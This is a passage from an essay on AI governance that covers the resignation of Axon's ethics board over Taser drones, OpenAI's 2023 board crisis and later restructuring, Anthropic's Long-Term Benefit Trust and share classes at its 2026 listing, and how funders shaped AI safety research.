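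This list comes from the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). People who have spent years on a board have reason to believe they made a difference, but these members were publicly denouncing Axon when they wrote this, so they had little reason to flatter it. It is harder to know what Axon would have done without them, because face recognition on police cameras was controversial enough that a cautious company might have avoided it anyway.

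In spring 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would use them only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead regardless, so they also worked out the controls a responsible trial would need, and they had begun writing a public report.

After the mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan on 2 June. It would install Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video and AI to analyse it. Fortune (2022) reported that an operator could ram the drone into an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance and had never considered this plan.

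Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, "not to go public with the weaponized drone plan." Friedman and eight other board members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now lost faith in the company.

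Smith had said the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school shootings, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He could have made this argument to the board first. The board's report on the smaller trial would have given the public something much better to debate.

Sources disagree about the size of the board:

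| Source | Members |
|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 11 |
| The Markup and Fortune | 12 |
| *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) | 13 |

Schuett and colleagues' figure of 11 members is too low, because 12 people had voted a few weeks earlier. The figure seems to come from a 2019 board report. The board most likely had 12 members, although there could have been a thirteenth who did not vote. Nine members resigned, but only eight had voted against the small trial, so at least one person who hadn't voted against it found the larger plan, or the way Axon announced it, unacceptable.

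Axon paused the project. The digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked the public and the board members for their opposition, and disclosed that one of its staff had been on the board. The resignations drew much more attention to the story, but Axon was already facing heavy criticism, so they were not the only reason for the pause.

In late 2022 Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. The council gives feedback on a limited number of products. Axon bought a maker of military drones the following year, The Markup reported.

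### Where each design failed

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has, such as money, information and outside expertise. The choices affect one another. Members of a board that reviews every major release, for instance, need far more time than members of one that comments on general principles.

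The two boards looked like this:

| Choice | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Discuss hard cases under the AI principles | Advise on police technology and inform the public about it |
| Legal structure | Outside advisers to a council that Google could close | Outside advisers, with staff support from a university project |
| Membership | Eight people, chosen by Google on criteria it had not published | 12 or 13 people; Axon chose the first ones |
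| Decision-making | Four meetings planned; no veto | Majority votes; two official meetings a year; advice not binding |
| Resources | About four days of each member's time | Modest pay, research help and early sight of products |

Google's council failed over its membership. Schuett and colleagues say that the first appointments can threaten a board's survival, and suggest that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should often make them. Such a committee might have foreseen that appointing Gibbens and James would offend the employees who had protested over Maven. It might also have appointed James anyway and explained why, which would at least have given Google a position to defend.

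The council collapsed before it could use the powers it had, so stronger powers would not have saved it. A veto would probably have made the quarrel worse, since the employees would have had even more reason to care who held it. Gregory and others may still be right that Google needed a body with real authority.

The members of Axon's board had relevant expertise and did the work, and the company sometimes took their advice. The board failed because Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, could ignore the rule about consulting it, and members resigned over this. Axon had promised to follow the rule, but the board could enforce it only through publicity.

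A contract requiring Axon to wait for the ethics board's opinion might have helped a little, because the members could have threatened to sue. But a court would probably have awarded only damages, and it is hard to say what an ethics board loses financially when a chief executive makes an announcement too early. A rule requiring Axon's directors to see the ethics board's advice before approving a new weapon would have been more useful, because the directors could overrule Smith.

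Legal structure contributed to both failures but doesn't fully explain either. Google could close its council in a day, and Axon could carry on after most of its ethics board had left. An independent foundation with its own money could have survived a few resignations, but it would still have needed the company's cooperation to learn about new products.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett and colleagues compare a handful of boards and consider how each design choice might reduce risk, but they do not estimate how much harm any board prevented. They think an extra layer of defence is worth having when the stakes are high, but note that it could backfire if other teams rely on the board and check their own work less carefully. Most of their cases are famous, and a board that quietly improved products or did nothing would be much less likely to attract attention.

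### Ethics washing

Many critics thought boards like these were never meant to restrain anyone. Green uses "ethics-washing" to mean adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force a company to make real concessions. He argues that technology companies' ethical commitments tend to be vague and toothless, and to focus on individual engineers' choices instead of on the business. The philosopher Evan Selinger told MIT Technology Review that Google's principles looked good on paper but were flexible enough that the company wouldn't have to give up any long-term growth plans.

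Google's council fits this description fairly well. VentureBeat's *Google's ethics council barely lasted a week* interpreted it as an attempt to signal to consumers and to lawmakers in Washington. James's article gives this reading some support. She asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left", so she evidently saw her seat as part of a political relationship.

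Bryson's account is evidence against the charge that Google only wanted good publicity, since a company with that aim would not have needed to spend a whole day on the weaknesses of an unpublished policy. But Bryson had heard about this day from Google and never saw it happen. Walker also said that, because of the risk of misuse, Google had already decided without the council not to sell face recognition. This suggests that some people at Google took the problem seriously, and that the company could make an important ethical decision without outside advisers.

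The charge of ethics washing fits Axon less well. Its board changed products and led the company to support legislation on licence plate readers, whereas ethics washing is supposed to keep legislation away. The members also believed they had helped activists, lawmakers and Axon's competitors by revealing what a police supplier was planning. Axon still benefited from their reputations for years, and they could not stop the company when its chief executive wanted to move quickly. A board can be useful to the public and to a company's image at the same time.

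In *Technology Ethics in Action*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti looks for a middle way between ethics washing and "ethics-bashing", which means dismissing all ethical work because companies abuse it. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University told MIT Technology Review that ethics boards are "nobody's day job", and recommended giving power to companies' opponents. Google's own employees are a good example, because they had more effect on the council than any of its members did, even without a seat on it.

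### What the outsiders had to gain

Incentives also help to explain why Google's council collapsed so quickly. A professor who joined could expect a few days of discussion and perhaps some influence on a policy. In return, Google gained the use of a reputation the professor had built over a career. Once colleagues were signing a letter against the council, staying put that reputation at risk, and a member who resigned gave up very little. Google also had little reason to keep the council, which was supposed to reassure people and was now doing the opposite.

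James had other reasons to join. The Heritage Foundation depended on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience, and was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative opinions. James thought the invitation showed that the company wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly. Her interest in Google's decisions was not improper, but it had little to do with making AI safe.

Such incentives do not necessarily doom every outside board. Axon's members also had reputations to protect, and they advised a company that sells weapons to the police, yet most of them stayed through several rejections before leaving. They may have stayed because they had seen products change and could publish what they learned, while Google's members came under attack before they had achieved anything.

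This comparison rests on two boards, and no study seems to compare the products of companies with and without an outside board. The nearest recent work, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), is about employees and is based on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. These professionals had little authority over product teams, and often got changes made by presenting ethics as part of product quality or preparation for regulation. That approach works for a biased or unreliable product, but it would have been little help against the Taser drone, which Axon's board opposed regardless of whether it worked.

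## Nonprofit and trustee control put to the test, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, while the advisers on Google's and Axon's ethics boards could only object or resign. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) concludes from this in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look.

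### Four votes out of six

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still governed the for-profit partnership it had set up in 2019, so a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could replace the chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman that month, even Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, heard only shortly before the public did.

The board had shrunk from nine members to six earlier that year, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever remained, along with three directors who did not work for OpenAI: Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously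 friendly with Altman. The three departures had created that majority.

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

### Five days in November

Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

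On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised everyone at OpenAI a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, starting with Murati. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Many of the signatories were no doubt loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Colleagues could also see who had signed. The letter is good evidence that the staff would not work for this board, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the charges against Altman.

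The staff also complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This was legally defensible, since the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the business. But the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, a company with no charity controlling it. Nadella said afterwards that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Letting OpenAI collapse would therefore have ended the charity's influence over the technology without slowing its development much.

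Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman and Brockman lost their seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. The directors won these concessions because nobody could remove them without their agreement.

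### The case against Altman and the case against the board

The directors' reasons came out slowly. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the evidence was screenshots from Murati. He had not checked some of the stories with the people involved, and conceded that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

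Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also accused him of several times giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) gives an example from late 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that the panel had approved only one.

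Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That explains why they gave Microsoft and the staff so little warning, but not why they had no fuller statement ready the next day, when hundreds of employees were asking what Altman had done.

Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Some of his supporters blamed effective altruism. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in *The Information* that the directors had misapplied its ideas and might have set back the benefits of AI. Two of the directors did have ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures. But Sutskever and D'Angelo were not known as effective altruists, and the complaints made public since then are mostly about Altman's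 honesty. Shear said within a day of his appointment that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, with Taylor and Summers supervising. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the underlying evidence. WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

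OpenAI has used this conclusion to argue that the crisis had nothing to do with safety. Toner's complaint still stands, because it was about whether the board could trust Altman, not about a particular product. A part-time board learns about a company's safety work mainly from the chief executive, so directors who can't trust him can't do their job even if every current product is harmless. Readers have to take the summary largely on trust, since Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But they had no evident reason to protect the old board, which makes WilmerHale's finding that the old board acted within its powers more believable.

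Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate AI companies. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine and defended Altman's leadership. The directors' mistakes make the episode an imperfect test of Toner and McCauley's claim. The board might have kept enough employees to survive if it had documented its case, prepared an explanation and chosen a successor whom the staff respected. Even then, it would have faced a partner ready to hire everyone who left.

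### The charity after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up control of the business in exchange for shares. Investors wanted an ordinary company. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round that could be cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

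OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

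Shares replaced the old caps on investors' returns. The foundation now does better if OpenAI is merely very successful, because it no longer has to wait for investors to collect hundreds of billions of dollars. It probably does worse if AGI makes OpenAI the most profitable company in history, because under the old arrangement it would have received everything above the caps. The warrant makes up for some of the difference.

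The foundation kept more control than OpenAI had first proposed. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant governance changes.

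The Delaware rule is unusually strong. Directors of a public benefit corporation can normally defend almost any decision as a reasonable balance between purpose and profit, but OpenAI's directors can't weigh profit against purpose on safety questions. They still have to decide what counts as a safety question. A delay to study a model's ability to help with cyberattacks clearly counts, but they may see a decision to spend less on safety research and more on a product as ordinary budgeting.

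The foundation's greatest weakness is that many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, prefers the settlement to the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two of the foundation's directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, observes the company's meetings without a vote.

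Management still makes everyday decisions about releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. That decision stands unless the committee steps in. Aprill points out that outsiders can hardly judge how well this works because the company doesn't have to publish much about it. For example, if Kolter's committee persuaded Altman to postpone a model, the public might hear only that the model was late.

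At the restructuring, the foundation said it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI, but set no deadline.

### The verdict in Musk's case

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman over the transformation in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He mainly argued that he had given his money to a charity, and that its leaders had enriched themselves by turning it into a business.

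In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The time limit for suing generally starts when people know, or should have known, about the harm. OpenAI had announced its profit-making partnership in March 2019, and Musk had discussed such plans with the other founders as early as 2017. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to him or misused charitable money.

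The jury therefore found for OpenAI without deciding whether Musk's allegations were true. No court has ruled on whether the charity received a fair price for what it gave up. The closest thing to an official judgement is the two attorneys general's decision not to object, which they reached through private negotiations with OpenAI. Their advantage was that they could demand changes for the future, whereas a verdict for Musk would mainly have addressed the past.

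### How Anthropic's trust works

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They chose a public benefit corporation with a separate group of trustees, and described the design in September 2023, two months before Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect and remove some directors.

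Anthropic's trustees were supposed to gain power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who had worked on the design, describes a board of five on which the trustees would elect one director, then two, then three. The delay gave the founders and investors time to see how the trustees behaved before the directors they elected held a majority. It also meant that those directors could not outvote the rest of the board during the years when Anthropic was establishing how it would work.

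Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who included Christiano and Neil "Buddy" Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the shareholders formally have a say in later appointments. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees might help preserve Anthropic's mission, or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

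By October 2026 only Shah remained of the original five. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. None of the four made a career in AI safety, though Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four are used to running or advising large institutions, so they may be better than alignment researchers at replacing a chief executive, but they will depend more on Anthropic's own staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

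The company's board had grown to seven by then, with four seats for the trustees to fill. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, works out who held each seat before the company sold shares to the public:

| Who elects the director | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
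| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The vacancy left the trustees' choices without a majority on the board. The trustees had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April, which gave their choices four of the seven seats. Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He could not have broken a tie if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. But a tied motion normally fails, so he would have kept his job anyway. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

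### How shareholders can change the trust

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic calls a failsafe. The share of votes needed rises as the trustees gain power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that outsiders can't tell how much power the trust has without knowing the thresholds. If a few large investors could reach a threshold together, the trustees would keep their seats only as long as those investors approved of them.

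A legitimate reason for an override is that trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue some eccentric purpose, and nobody could otherwise remove them. OpenAI's investors had no such protection in 2023 and relied on a staff revolt. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum also questions a provision that lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders, enforce the trust agreement. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue trustees for misconduct. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead of particular people, so somebody else needs the right to sue. Still, it is odd to give that right to shareholders, whom the trust is meant to resist, and not to any representative of the public.

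loops found nothing in the charter itself that would let shareholders override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one would need the trust's consent, so the override must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October 2026. Nor had it published a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trustees can appoint. A reader could see most of the trustees' powers but not the conditions for taking them away.

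### What the 2026 filing added

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not elect |
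| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

Founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because control does not depend on ownership. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders has about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The single Class F share, which carries no right to any profit, would still have 50.1% of the vote after that.

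If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An outsider who bought most of the voting shares would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors chosen by shareholders, and would still face the trust's majority on the board.

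The founders and the trust have different powers, which should not be added together. The founders decide general shareholder votes, while the trust fills most of the board. Neither runs the company day to day. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors who will take it seriously.

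Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is safe as long as either group supports it. Anthropic's rules in effect give its founders and employees the power that OpenAI's chief executive and staff gained by threatening to leave. This is more orderly than a mass resignation, and it protects the trustees from investors acting alone. But it leaves the final decision to people who own a great deal of Anthropic's stock, when the trustees might be asking them to give up money.

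The trust's power to elect most of the board also weakens another check as a side effect, because it leads Nasdaq to treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some rules. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, whose members would otherwise have to be independent. Two directors chosen by the trust, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee.

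Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders. They can sue if they think the directors have ignored the company's public purpose, but Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders who together own at least $2 million of stock. Investors who think Anthropic puts too little weight on profit seem more likely to sue than those who think it puts too much.

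Public benefit status does protect directors who want to turn money down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for an important public forum, but he offered so much that their duty to shareholders obliged them to sell. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests too. The law permits them to refuse an offer, but largely leaves them to decide when humanity's benefit requires refusing.

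### What would test the trust

OpenAI's new structure and Anthropic's trust put different things in the hands of people outside management:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | Its sitting directors | Its sitting trustees |
| How many company directors does it elect? | All of them | Four of seven |
| What does it own? | About 26% of the company | One share with no financial value |
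| Can it stop a release? | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it elects |
| Who can restrain it? | The two attorneys general | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The trustees have no money at stake, which is their main advantage over the foundation's directors, but the foundation has more direct power over a dangerous model. Frazier saw no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board about releases. Management could therefore release a powerful model before the trust's directors had voted on it. Those directors could object only if they learned enough about the model in time.

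Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. OpenAI's directors had no equivalent protection when they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. But a requirement to give notice of a transfer does not necessarily cover a release, and advance notice helps only if the trustees have time to understand it.

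Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic accepted some costs when it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. The refusal is some evidence of how the founders, who could have signed as Google did, respond to such a test, but it reveals little about the trust because there is no sign that the trustees had to make them refuse.

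The trust will be tested only if its directors and the founders disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake. The directors might, for instance, vote to delay a model that a competitor was about to match, or to replace Dario Amodei. Observers could then see whether management obeyed, whether the founders and employees tried to use their override, and whether the trustees reappointed the directors who had opposed the founders. If no such disagreement occurs, outsiders won't know whether the trustees agreed with every important decision or didn't object because they expected to lose.

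The practical pressures of 2023 would return in any such dispute. Anthropic's staff joined a company run by its founders, and most of them could find work elsewhere within days. Its board would have somewhat more financial room than OpenAI's had. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the share sale, so no single investor could force it to give in by withholding money as quickly as Microsoft might have forced OpenAI. But he also estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and a long delay to a major model would make that very hard to pay for.

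The trustees could show some independence without a crisis by filling empty seats promptly, appointing a director with a record of criticising the company, or publishing the agreement that governs them. The hardest test may come only after the founders leave. Once fewer than three remain, the Class F share will lapse and the trust will have the most influence over who leads Anthropic. The trustees at that time will have been chosen by their predecessors and may never have had to overrule anyone.

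## Whether the money steered the research or sped up AI development

Anthropic's trustees are meant to restrain a company partly funded by people who feared AI. Critics accuse AI safety donors of deciding, through their grants, which dangers counted as "AI safety", and of helping to start the companies that now compete to build AGI.

### How a small field came to think alike

Few researchers can work for long on something nobody will pay for, so a dominant funder can shape a field without telling anyone what to conclude. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that what gets called AI safety affects which problems get priority and whose concerns institutions hear.

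Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied how ideas spread through the field's forums, papers and competitions. They argued that the field's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety research on the same forums. Donors paid for parts of this path. In 2022, for instance, the FTX Future Fund backed many organisations that strengthened the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws two warnings from the study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has great influence on policy.

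Ahmed and co-authors describe a community but don't measure the effect of any grant. They did not examine other groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth, so readers can't tell whether safety researchers are unusually alike. People who share a belief also tend to find one another without funding.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) objects to the ideas behind AI safety. It repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field grew out of several overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, with roots in eugenics. It adds that the field's view of catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks AI companies publish, which the companies wrote internally, without democratic debate. The complaint about the lack of debate is easier to check than the one about the field's origins. Where an idea came from is weak evidence of whether it is right, or of how a grant affected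 the person who received it.

Researchers themselves point to several pressures besides donors. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about studies that collect data directly from people, and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee, a governance academic, said of a conference meant for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence". But technical researchers and sociotechnical researchers, who look at AI in its social setting, gave lack of funding nearly the same rating as an obstacle to such studies (2.1 and 2.2 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 4).

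Cost and supervisors both influenced what the interviewees studied. One interviewee had to give up a $300,000 experiment after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. One student described an adviser who only wanted to improve on benchmarks and achieve AGI. These pressures would narrow research even if no donor favoured a particular theory.

Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety at the twelve conferences they studied, which is some evidence that safety donors did not crowd out research on present harms. However, three of the conferences specialise in these subjects, which may have evened out the numbers, and a count of papers can't show which group had more money. They mention separate funding streams as one reason the communities stay apart, but they measured only co-authorship.

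*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that the motives for safety research varied widely, and on that basis rejected the idea that AI safety is mainly a response to existential risk. That result depends heavily on which papers the reviewer counts as safety research, which is the point in dispute.

### Company money in universities

Companies that fund research, like donors, can have an interest in the results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which set up a council in the 1950s to pay for independent research on smoking and health. The council funded a good deal of sound science, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The industry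 could therefore steer science by choosing which questions to fund, without asking anyone to falsify results.

To see how far technology companies could do the same, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched websites and CVs for awards or grants from a list of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also made a wider count that included former jobs, internships and support during graduate study. These are the results for people whose funding they could establish:

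| Faculty | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie, past or present |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

People who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI researchers. On the wider count they were somewhat more likely to have a tie, but with only 33 people, the gap is about three people. The companies evidently paid for AI research in general, with little sign here that they singled out ethicists.

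Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine whether 16 more people who had written on ethics had received direct funding. Depending on how many had, the true share lies between 39% and 71%.

Abdalla and Abdalla say in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that they can't prove any intention to influence academics. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release documents. The nearest equivalent in the paper is leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Those instructions went to Google's own staff, though they would also have affected academics who co-wrote papers with those staff.

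Companies can have power over researchers they don't pay. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that recent progress in AI came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies control. Academics need access to both to study modern AI, so the industry gains influence over the people best placed to criticise it. Whittaker calls this capture and compares it with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what universities studied and punished dissenters.

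Later figures partly support Whittaker. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. But 12% of the company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These data would miss much of what worries Whittaker, because a laboratory may depend on a company's models without having a grant to acknowledge.

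Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closest to measuring what companies choose to study. They sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion or errors in medical settings.

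Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because findings that a product causes harm could hurt the company selling it. That is plausible, but academics with no product to protect neglected the same subjects almost as much. The figure for universities was only 6%, perhaps because companies don't share their data on how people use their systems.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

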